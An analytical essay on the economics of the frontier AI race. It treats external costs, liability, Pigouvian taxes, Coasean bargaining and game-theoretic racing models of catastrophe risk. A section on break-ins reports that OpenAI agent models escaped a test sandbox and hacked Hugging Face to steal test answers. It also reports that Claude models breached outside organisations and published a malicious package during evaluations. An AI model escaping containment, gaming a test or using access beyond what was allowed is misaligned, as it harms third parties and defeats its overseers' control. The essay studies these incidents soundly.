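# Regulating the race among AI developers without a pause: external costs and policy options

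## External costs, racing developers and regulation without a pause

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026, the leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind. They compete with one another and with developers in China to release the next, more capable model first. Moving fast earns them money, but it also creates dangers, from cyberattacks to a loss of human control over AI systems. Much of the damage would fall on people who neither build the models nor buy them. Economists call such damage an external cost, and for about a century they have studied ways to make those who cause it take it into account.

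A government can regulate the race among AI developers without ordering anyone to stop. It can make developers liable in court, require them to carry insurance, tax risky activity or subsidise safety research, set safety standards, demand disclosure, or change the rules on how rivals may compete and cooperate. How well these measures would work depends on why developers hurry and how much of the harm they already bear.

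### Why being first pays

Customers move to the best model quickly. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly 13.5 times its revenue a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), an account of the prospectus the company filed in October before offering shares to the public. Customers may also leave quickly, though the evidence for this is thinner. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counted as a disappointment. Mowshowitz attributed it largely to a period when users found Anthropic's models less impressive than OpenAI's, but he also mentioned problems over data retention and a possible summer lull. Revenue still grew quickly, so any loss from falling behind was small.

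Investors add to the pressure. Press reports before the filing put Anthropic's target valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, compared with $1.77 trillion for SpaceX when it listed in June. People who buy shares at such prices are paying for profits that the company has yet to make. OpenAI is also preparing a listing, and Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, described both companies as under pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. She cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on AI will exceed $7 trillion over five years. To profit from that spending, a developer has to outpace its competitors and keep its customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic alone has committed to about $800 billion of computing power, which it must pay for whether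 or not it holds the lead.

Mowshowitz also took two statements of strategy from the prospectus, that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do much of the work of building the next AI, and that it will not slow down on its own. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the underlying incentive by assuming that each developer's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Under that assumption, a developer that stands still earns less as its rival improves, even though its own model is no worse.

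### What a developer leaves out of account

The social cost of an activity is its total cost to everyone. The private cost is the part that falls on whoever carries out the activity. An external cost, or externality, is a cost that falls on people who neither carry out the activity nor trade with those who do. Internalising an external cost means making those who cause it bear it, so that they take it into account in their decisions.

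Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. This is a small example of an external cost, because the owners of those systems, unlike dissatisfied customers, could not cancel a contract or ask for a lower price. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its technology could also pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read the warning can pay less for the shares, but everyone else bears the risk without taking part in the sale.

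A short formula shows what follows for a developer's choices. Let s stand for safety effort: the money, computing power, staff and time that go into making a model less likely to cause harm. Let c(s) be what that effort costs, and let L(s) be the expected total loss, which is each possible harm multiplied by its probability and added up over everyone it would hurt. The developer bears only a share of that loss, a, through court damages, lost custom or harm to its own business. It therefore chooses s to minimise

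c(s) + a·L(s)

while a person who gave everyone's losses equal weight would minimise c(s) + L(s), the same sum with a = 1. The developer adds effort until one more dollar lowers its own share of the expected loss by exactly a dollar, or in symbols until c′(s) = −a·L′(s). If a is one tenth, it stops at a point where the next dollar would still have saved other people nine.

Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point. The measure is worth $100 million to society, twice its price. A developer that bears a tenth of the loss gains only $10 million from it, so it does not buy the measure, even if it knows the odds and means no harm. It would buy the measure only if it bore at least half of the loss.

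Most safety effort comes in degrees, and then the share matters in a less obvious way. Take an expected loss of $1 billion at the outset and suppose, purely for illustration, that every further $50 million of effort halves it. The formula then gives these results, in millions of dollars:

| Share of loss the developer bears | Safety spending it chooses | Expected loss that remains | Total cost to society |
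|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 24 | 721 | 745 |
| One half | 140 | 144 | 284 |
| All of it | 190 | 72 | 262 |

Raising the share of the harm that developers bear from a tenth to a half secures about 95% of the possible saving. The exact figure depends on the assumed halving, but the pattern holds wherever the early safety measures are the cheap ones. A court or tax office that makes developers bear half of the harm may therefore achieve most of what a perfect one would. Some expected loss remains even in the bottom row, because eliminating it would cost more than it saved. This is one reason economists tend to prefer a price on harm to a ban on whatever might cause it.

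Competition raises the cost of safety effort, c(s). Safety effort takes time, and a month of extra testing costs a developer more when a rival may release a better model in that month. Much of this extra cost is private, because the rival gains the customers that the developer loses, and society as a whole loses little. Racing developers thus have two reasons to put too little effort into safety: they take too little of the harm into account, and delay costs them more than it costs society.

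### Pigou's remedy and Coase's

The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic answer in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which is to put a price on the harm. In the example above, outsiders bear nine tenths of the loss, so each percentage point of risk costs them $90 million. If the state charges the developer that amount, the $50 million measure saves the developer $90 million in charges and $10 million of its own expected loss, so it buys the measure without being ordered to. Officials need not know which safety measures work or what they cost, because the charge gives the developer a strong reason to find the cheapest ones that work. Officials do need to know how large and how likely the harm is, and for the worst AI risks nobody has a reliable figure for either.

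Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people will reach the efficient result without a tax if they can bargain at no cost and the law is clear about who has which rights. If one large city stood to suffer the whole external loss, the measure would be worth $90 million to the city, and the developer would need a little over $40 million to adopt it, so any payment in between would leave both better off. If the law instead gave the city a right to be free of the risk, the developer would have to buy the city's consent, and it would adopt the measure to make that consent cheaper. Coase also stressed that protecting the city by stopping the developer harms the developer and its customers, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

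If the city were replaced by ten million people who would each gain $9 from the measure, a contribution of a little over $4 each would pay for it, but finding them and agreeing terms would cost far more than that. Each person also does best by letting the others pay, because the measure protects even those who don't contribute. If the law gives each of them a right to refuse, the developer needs all ten million to agree, and any one person can hold out for a larger payment. Many of those at risk live abroad or do not know that they are at risk, and some are not yet born. A race adds a difficulty that was absent from Coase's examples of neighbouring landowners. An agreement with one developer adds little safety if its rivals carry on as before, so the victims would have to reach agreements with every developer at once.

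Coase concluded that the choice of legal rule matters a great deal where bargaining is costly. Government policies act on different parts of the formula. Liability and taxes raise a, the developer's share. Subsidies lower c(s). Safety standards set a minimum for s. Disclosure changes none of these at first, but it gives courts, insurers and customers the information they need to respond.

### A pause, a speed limit and a price

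A pause halts the training of more capable models for a time. Pacing deliberately limits how fast capability advances, short of a lasting halt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguished the two when he called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that developers should take the time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, but included speed limits among his principles for legislation.

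Liability, taxes and similar instruments differ from both because they set no date and no ceiling. A developer can still go as fast as it likes, but these rules change how much it pays for doing so. They can therefore slow development, although their supporters sometimes present them as a way to get safety without losing speed. Suppose a developer can release a model in March or wait until April. Releasing in March brings it $200 million in extra profit and adds five percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion harm, an expected loss of $500 million. A developer that bears a tenth of the loss expects to pay $50 million, which is less than the extra profit, so it releases in March. One that bears half expects to pay $250 million, so it waits until April.

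How much a price slows development depends on what else a developer can do to reduce the danger. If twenty more testers and a larger share of its computing power would remove most of the added risk before the planned release, the developer will pay for them and release on schedule. If the danger comes from speed itself, because nobody has had time to understand what the last model can do, the developer can lower its bill only by waiting. "Without a pause" therefore means that no authority orders a halt. Development may still slow, and a rule that changed neither safety effort nor speed would have failed.

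A serious objection is that speed has external benefits as well as external costs. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a patient who survives because a new drug arrives a month earlier gains far more than the developer earns from it. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused but received only part of the benefit might move more slowly than would be best for everyone. A subsidy for the external benefits could in principle correct this, as a tax does for the external harm, but a legislator would still have to judge which of the two is larger at the margin. That judgement, more than any point of theory, divides people who want development to slow from people who do not.

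### What developers and the president said in 2026

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he replied, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In a separate session with Amodei, he spoke more mildly of a "slightly slower pace", which would require coordination. Amodei thought AI might surpass people at everything within a year or two, but said he wished for Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them was "very hard", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He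 said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two could work it out.

Only Hassabis answered the question of whether he would accept a pause if all others did. Later accounts, including Fudenberg and Koh's, merge the two sessions, which makes both men seem to accept one. One of them closed the joint session by saying that more time would be better for the world, but the Forum attributes the remark to Hassabis and Transformer attributes it to Amodei. Neither man gave anything up by making these statements, and an offer that depends on every rival in the world is safe to make. Their statements still fit their incentives, because a developer that slows down alone bears all the losses from the delay and removes only its own part of the danger.

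By September the wish for outside restraint had spread. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI executives and researchers urging governments and rivals to impose it across the field. President Trump declined. Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that, the day after Amodei's call for pacing, he told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but did not name any. David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the developers that they set the pace and could slow down by themselves, though each has reason not to do so alone. Chitwood's *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (2026) quoted a 14 September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail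 AI needs is a strong and smart president.

He rejected both a pause and a speed limit, but not every rule that would make haste more expensive. In the same post he claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and Mills listed him among those who point to civil or criminal liability for developers that fail to make their products safe. Liability strong enough to matter would delay some releases, so this position is in tension with his rejection of a speed limit. By November the White House had also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own proposal to place independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each developer.

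## Which costs of AI development fall on outsiders

People blame the AI race for stolen data, fake nude pictures, higher electricity prices and lost jobs. Only some of these are external costs. Taxes and damages can correct external costs but may make things worse when applied to other harms. They also work only if someone can trace the harm to a developer and estimate its cost in money.

### Break-ins by AI agents

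In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed. Hugging Face works with OpenAI on other matters, but a trade removes an external cost only if its terms cover the harm, and business agreements do not normally allow one company to hack the other.

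The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations during those runs. In the most serious case, a model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company that the model had never targeted.

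In both cases, the developer had to identify who was responsible. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI traced it to its own models. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, although the earliest dated from April. If Anthropic had not looked, neither organisation would have known whom to ask for compensation.

It is no easier to estimate the harm in money. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The $100 million was the price of a remedy, not an estimate of the company's losses. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following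 Hugging Face hack* that an advocacy group, not Hugging Face, sued OpenAI over the breach in September. The group asked the court to stop the agents from hacking again, which, unlike damages, requires no figure for the loss. OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

Neither developer blamed haste for its break-ins. But OpenAI said it had since tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity", and a race makes developers reluctant to slow their research before a break-in happens.

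### Attacks and fake images made by users

When a criminal pays to use a developer's model and attacks a hospital's computers with it, the hospital bears costs even though it had no part in the transaction. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count legal bills, insurance and stronger defences among the costs, as well as the damage itself. Hospitals pay some of these costs even if they are never attacked.

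Tracing an attack's harm to a model means finding the attacker, showing that the model helped, and working out what the attacker could have done without it. Suppose an attack that would do $10 million of damage has a 40% chance of success with older tools and a 60% chance with the new model. The model adds $2 million to the expected loss, and only that increase is an external cost of releasing it. Whether the developer or the user should pay is a question for liability law.

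The costs of a biological attack would also fall on outsiders, but the victims could live in any country, and there is no record of past losses from which to estimate those costs. Developers have nonetheless taken some account of this risk. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed.

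The Safety Report uses fake intimate images as an example of market failure. A woman whose face is put on a sexual image suffers psychological and social harm, even though she may never have used an AI product. Unlike the organisations that Claude broke into, she may well know about the harm but not which model produced the image. No market puts a price on her distress, and Bengio and colleagues note that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe such abuse is.

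The Safety Report argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that competition weakens this incentive further. It also expresses doubt that existing liability law suits these harms, because responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The report recommends no policies. It is right to emphasise tracing, but a victim who can identify the developer still bears the loss until a court or regulator shifts it to the developer, or the developer accepts it voluntarily.

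### Losing control of a model

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The break-ins of 2026 fell short of that. They were failures of containment that affected a handful of victims and came to a definite end. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said of OpenAI's agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Anthropic likewise saw no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own.

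A lasting loss of control could hurt everyone, including the developer's own staff and shareholders, but most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Some people argue that the danger is not external, since a developer that understood it would hold back for its own sake. That self-interest is weak when the risk is small. Suppose a release raises the chance that everyone dies by one in a million. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the expected loss is $10,000 for the thousand people with the most say over the release, combined, and $80 billion for everyone else. A one-in-ten chance of death would deter most of those thousand people without any rule. Shared danger therefore restrains large gambles better than small ones, and small ones add up when several developers take them every few months.

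This is the hardest harm to measure. Faivre and Cen call its probability and expected size inherently speculative, and there would be no second chance to correct a bad estimate.

### Higher power bills and lost jobs

According to Faivre and Cen, the electricity company AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. It is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to AI. Economists would usually say that the increase is not an external cost, although it resembles one because the households buy their power from a utility, not from an AI developer.

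Suppose data centres raise the price of electricity by two cents a unit in a region where households buy 100 million units a year. The households pay $2 million more, which goes to the sellers of electricity. This transfers money without destroying anything, unlike a break-in, which uses up days of repair work. The higher price also encourages people to save power and companies to generate more of it. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and it is usually not a market failure. A tax to cancel it would keep out data centres even where the power was worth more to them than it cost to produce. If poor households cannot afford their bills, the better remedy is redistribution, such as a rebate.

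The rule assumes that prices reflect costs, but electricity prices often do not. A utility may build lines and power stations for a data centre that then uses less electricity than it forecast, and regulators may let the utility recover the cost from all its customers. Ohio's utilities commission responded by making large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. This internalises the cost without a tax. Water shortages and pollution near data centres are also external costs. Faivre and Cen treat rising bills as strong evidence of an externality, which is persuasive for unused capacity and grid upgrades, but a higher price alone does not establish one.

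The same logic applies to lost jobs. A worker replaced by AI trades with an employer, who trades with the developer. The employer saves most of what she loses in wages and passes part of the saving on to customers through lower prices. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing workers is not in itself an externality, but describe two ways it can lead to one.

The clearer of these costs is lost tax revenue. Suppose an employee costs her employer $100,000, of which $25,000 is tax, and the remaining $75,000 is just enough to make the job worth her time. An AI system can do the same work for $90,000. If the employer replaces her, it saves $10,000, the treasury loses $25,000, and she is no worse off, so the country as a whole loses $15,000. The other cost concerns demand. Faivre and Cen cite an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that a company that lays off staff keeps the whole saving, while other companies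 lose those workers as customers. This matters only if total spending falls, and it need not fall if shareholders and customers spend what they save.

Missing insurance is a further exception. Nobody can buy a policy that pays out if AI makes their profession obsolete. If such policies existed, people who expected to gain from AI could have sold them to people who feared it. Without them, a price change can ruin some families while bringing only modest gains to others, and slower adoption or public insurance might improve on the market outcome. The size of the problem is also uncertain, because it is hard to distinguish workers AI has replaced from workers it has made more productive.

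### When nobody knows the harm, or only the customer doesn't

A developer can also cause harm because it misjudges the danger. The earlier $50 million safety measure lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point. If the developer would bear the whole loss but believes the measure lowers the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it values the measure at $10 million and does not buy it. Making the developer pay for harm cannot help, because it already expects to bear the whole loss. It needs a better estimate of the danger, which research, testing and shared incident reports can supply.

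In practice, this kind of ignorance overlaps with the problem of external costs, because a developer that will not pay for a harm has less reason to find out about it. Some people think ignorance is the main danger from AI, and if it were unrelated to external costs, a tax on developers would achieve little against it. Anthropic and the outside company that ran its tests did not know that the test machines could reach the internet. Yet Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. A developer that expected to pay for break-ins might have looked in April. This is easier to say in hindsight, because Anthropic had learned what to search for from OpenAI's disclosure.

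AI can also harm misinformed customers. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although they scored about as well as other models on standard tests. A customer who follows such advice trades with the developer, and would have paid less or gone elsewhere if he had known the model was more error-prone. Honest labelling or a right to compensation may be enough to protect him. Labelling does much less for outsiders, because a buyer who learns that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers may want it more.

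The Safety Report also distinguishes market failures from gaps in scientific knowledge and from information that developers withhold. Solving the scientific problems would not change developers' incentives.

### Benefits that developers don't collect

AI development also helps people who pay nothing for it. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own break-ins, and OpenAI reported the flaw its models had used to the maker of the faulty software, so that other users could have it repaired. Rivals and universities can also build on published research without paying for it. Cheaper medicine is only partly an external benefit. A drug that stops an infection spreading protects people who never take it, and that protection is external. A lower price for the patient is a price effect, like lost wages, so anyone who leaves lost wages out of the external costs must also leave the lower price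 out of the external benefits.

If external benefits exceed external costs, standard theory recommends a subsidy, because developers left to themselves would produce too little AI. This argument is sound but incomplete, because a favourable total can include harm that would be cheap to prevent. Suppose a model brings outsiders $300 million of benefits and $200 million of harm, and $20 million of safety effort would remove $150 million of the harm. The effort would raise outsiders' net gain from $100 million to $250 million, or $230 million after subtracting its cost. A subsidy for releasing the model would not persuade the developer to make the effort, but a charge for the harm would, and the government could use both.

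### Resilience and the rules for developers

Outsiders can also protect themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to make it central. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example through backups, quick software repairs and early detection of epidemics. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on making each model safe or keeping it out of the wrong hands. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

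The charge on a developer should depend on how much it would cost outsiders to protect themselves. If a hospital can prevent a $10 million loss by spending $1 million on backups, and the developer would have to spend $20 million to prevent it, the hospital should buy the backups. The external cost is then $1 million, and charging the developer the full $10 million would make it too cautious. Compensation can also discourage protection, because a hospital that can recover every loss in court has little reason to buy backups. If the developer pays a tax to the state instead, the hospital still bears its own losses and has a reason to prevent them.

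Resilience also covers dangers that rules for developers miss. It protects a hospital just as well against a model that a foreign developer has released for free. Some of the danger also comes from the people who install AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. A rule for developers does not directly govern how a power company uses the AI it buys.

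Developers are much better placed than outsiders to prevent other harms. A woman can do little to stop a stranger from faking pictures of her. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have prevented its break-ins, or made them less likely, by checking the test machines' internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. Those steps would surely have cost less than having every company on the internet prepare for the break-ins. Resilience also takes time to build, and faster development leaves less time to build it. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe, but they accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time. The two approaches could be combined, as in Delangue's request for computing power, under which OpenAI would have paid and outsiders would have built the defences.

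## How a race for first place raises the danger

Competition gives each developer more to lose by delaying, and it means that one developer's caution no longer determines how much danger everyone faces. Philosophers and economists have modelled these effects since 2013, and a model from November 2026 roughly estimates their size.

### Trading safety for a better place

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a number µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level then matters. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every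 team.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount, its chance of finishing first rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s·e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the races the team would have won anyway, which are one in n. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

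s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and µ reflects how much skill counts. When µ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60%. A larger µ also lowers the chance of disaster, because teams gain less by cutting corners when skill counts for more.

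This risk-taking doesn't change either team's odds of winning. In the example with two teams and a 50% chance of disaster, each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would be 0.5. If only one team took full precautions, it would win just one race in eight. In this model, the danger comes entirely from the contest effect, which is the private gain from speed that comes only from taking the prize from a rival and adds nothing to the total. A team without rivals would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions is falling behind in the race. The model overstates how safe a monopolist would be, since a real one also has to pay for safety effort and can ignore harm to outsiders, but it isolates the effect of competition.

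More teams also mean more danger when every team knows the others' capabilities. When each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters enough, because weak teams take the largest risks and become less likely to win. People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development.

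### Why staying out does not help

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model developers that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. The developers are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed raises a developer's chance of getting there first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the developer down. When the same total resources are split among more developers, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. One possible reason, based on the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, is that a developer with many rivals seldom wins, so its own carelessness seldom decides the outcome and does it little harm.

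When the number of developers rises above a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI also changes from positive to negative for the developer that gets there, but developers still race to reach it.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Five developers with equal chances compete for a prize worth $30 billion. There is a 50% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, which would cost each of them $40 billion whether or not it took part. Even a developer that was sure to win would expect to lose $5 billion. Each developer that races has a one-in-ten chance of a safe win and a one-in-two chance of the catastrophe, so it expects to lose $17 billion. If it stays out while the other four carry on, it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of winning and expects to lose $20 billion, so it is better off racing. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public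 policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, Dziuda said of such developers that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

All five developers would be better off if nobody raced. Each therefore has a selfish reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone, and Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that AI companies' calls for regulation need not come from public spirit. At Davos, Hassabis gave conditional support for a pause, which fits this reasoning. It does not show whether he or any other executive was moved by profit or by concern for the public, because both motives lead to the same request.

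Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that the prospect of a worse catastrophe would not make developers stop. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI and the winner takes nearly everything. Let q be the chance that the AI is safe, W its value, I the cost of the investment and D the loss to each player from a catastrophe. The leader then expects q·W − (1 − q)·D − I and the follower expects −(1 − q)·D. When a player compares the two, the catastrophe term cancels out and only q·W − I remains. A larger D lowers the expected value of leading and following by the same amount, so deploying remains just as attractive relative to coming second. Tan calls the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

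The subtraction is correct, but it assumes that the rival would deploy just as soon and just as dangerously if the first player held back. In the example with five developers, staying out would be the better choice if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 7.5 percentage points, because the expected saving would exceed the $3 billion that racing is worth. If the catastrophe cost each developer $400 billion, a reduction of just over 0.75 points would be enough. A developer therefore needs less influence to justify restraint when the shared loss is larger. Tan's conclusion holds for a developer that believes it has no influence, but that belief is hard to defend when only three or four companies are near the frontier.

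### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that each developer has some influence over the danger and asks when a developer would accept one more month of delay. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

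The model represents danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes if none has happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from having a powerful AI model in use, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both parts. Delay therefore lets developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes the world for more months to AI models that are already dangerous.

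The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Gan writes V for the amount by which H falls if every developer takes one month longer. At racing speed, V is about 0.083, so a first month of delay by every developer would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

Four more symbols complete the condition:

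- N is the number of developers, which Gan sets at 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later. Gan uses 0.25%.
- k measures how much a head start counts. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^k. Gan uses 0.075, so a lead of one year multiplies the odds by about 2.5 and gives a developer with two level rivals a 55% chance of the prize.
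- p is the prize's share of what the whole industry is worth at the end, and Gan sets it at 0.5. The other half is business that the developers keep whoever wins.

Suppose one of the three arrives a month later while its rivals carry on as before. It loses 0.25% of its expected payoff by waiting. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by a twentieth, from 33.3% to about 31.7%. Because the prize makes up half of its expected payoff, this lowers the payoff by a further 2.5%, for a total loss of 2.75%.

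In return the developer reduces the hazard, but only by V/3, because its own models account for a third of the danger. It therefore accepts the delay if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%. In symbols, the condition is

V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)p/N, or V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

Now suppose a common rule makes all three arrive a month later. Their odds don't change, since one of them still wins the prize, and the hazard falls by the full V. The only loss is from the delay, so the delay is worthwhile whenever V ≥ r, or 0.25%.

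The racing developer therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the developers would if they decided together. Of the 8.25% it demands, 0.25% is for the wait itself, 0.50% is for the hazard externality and 7.5% is for the contest effect. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others, in this case its two rivals. The developer ignores this part because it gains nothing from making them safer by slowing down.

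### How much each force contributes

Gan then worked out how fast developers would go, and how dangerous the takeoff would be, with both forces at work, with either one removed, and under a common rule:

| Case | Hazard saving needed to accept a month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
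| Hazard externality removed | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Contest effect removed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other results are Gan's own. Progress slows much less than research spending falls because computing power doubles every six months in the model. A developer that puts a small share into research early has far more chips when it reaches the harder stages.

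The contest effect looks dominant if it is removed first, because the chance of catastrophe then falls by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest effect then lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

The shares differ because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that gets only a third of the benefit of its own restraint needs three times as much benefit to make up for any private loss. The hazard externality therefore triples the starting figure, raising it from 0.25% to 0.75% without the contest and from 2.75% to 8.25% with it. Gan averages the shares from the two orders and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest, but neither order is more correct than the other. A legislator who could deal with only one of the forces would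 learn more from the two middle rows of the table than from these shares.

More developers make the race faster in this model as well. The hazard saving needed for a month's delay rises from 5% with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two developers take almost 28 months and run a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five put everything they can into research, finish in under 15 months and run an 81% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes here that each added developer brings its own computing power, while the total hazard at a given speed stays the same. If every developer adds a fixed amount of hazard instead, each may slow down as others join, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

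### Where the numbers come from

The 75%, the 18 months and the three developers come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offered the figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it would be to keep AI under control. The figures and every result in the table therefore describe an illustrative scenario.

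Gan treats a 75% chance of catastrophe as the upper end of a range and repeats the exercise with 25%. The racing developer will then accept a month's delay only for a hazard saving of at least 1.7%, which is about seven times the common rule's figure, compared with 33 times in the 75% case. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 4%. Removing the contest closes 69% of that gap if it is done first and 20% if it is done after removing the hazard externality, and the average falls to 44%. At this level of danger, the hazard externality matters more on average than the contest.

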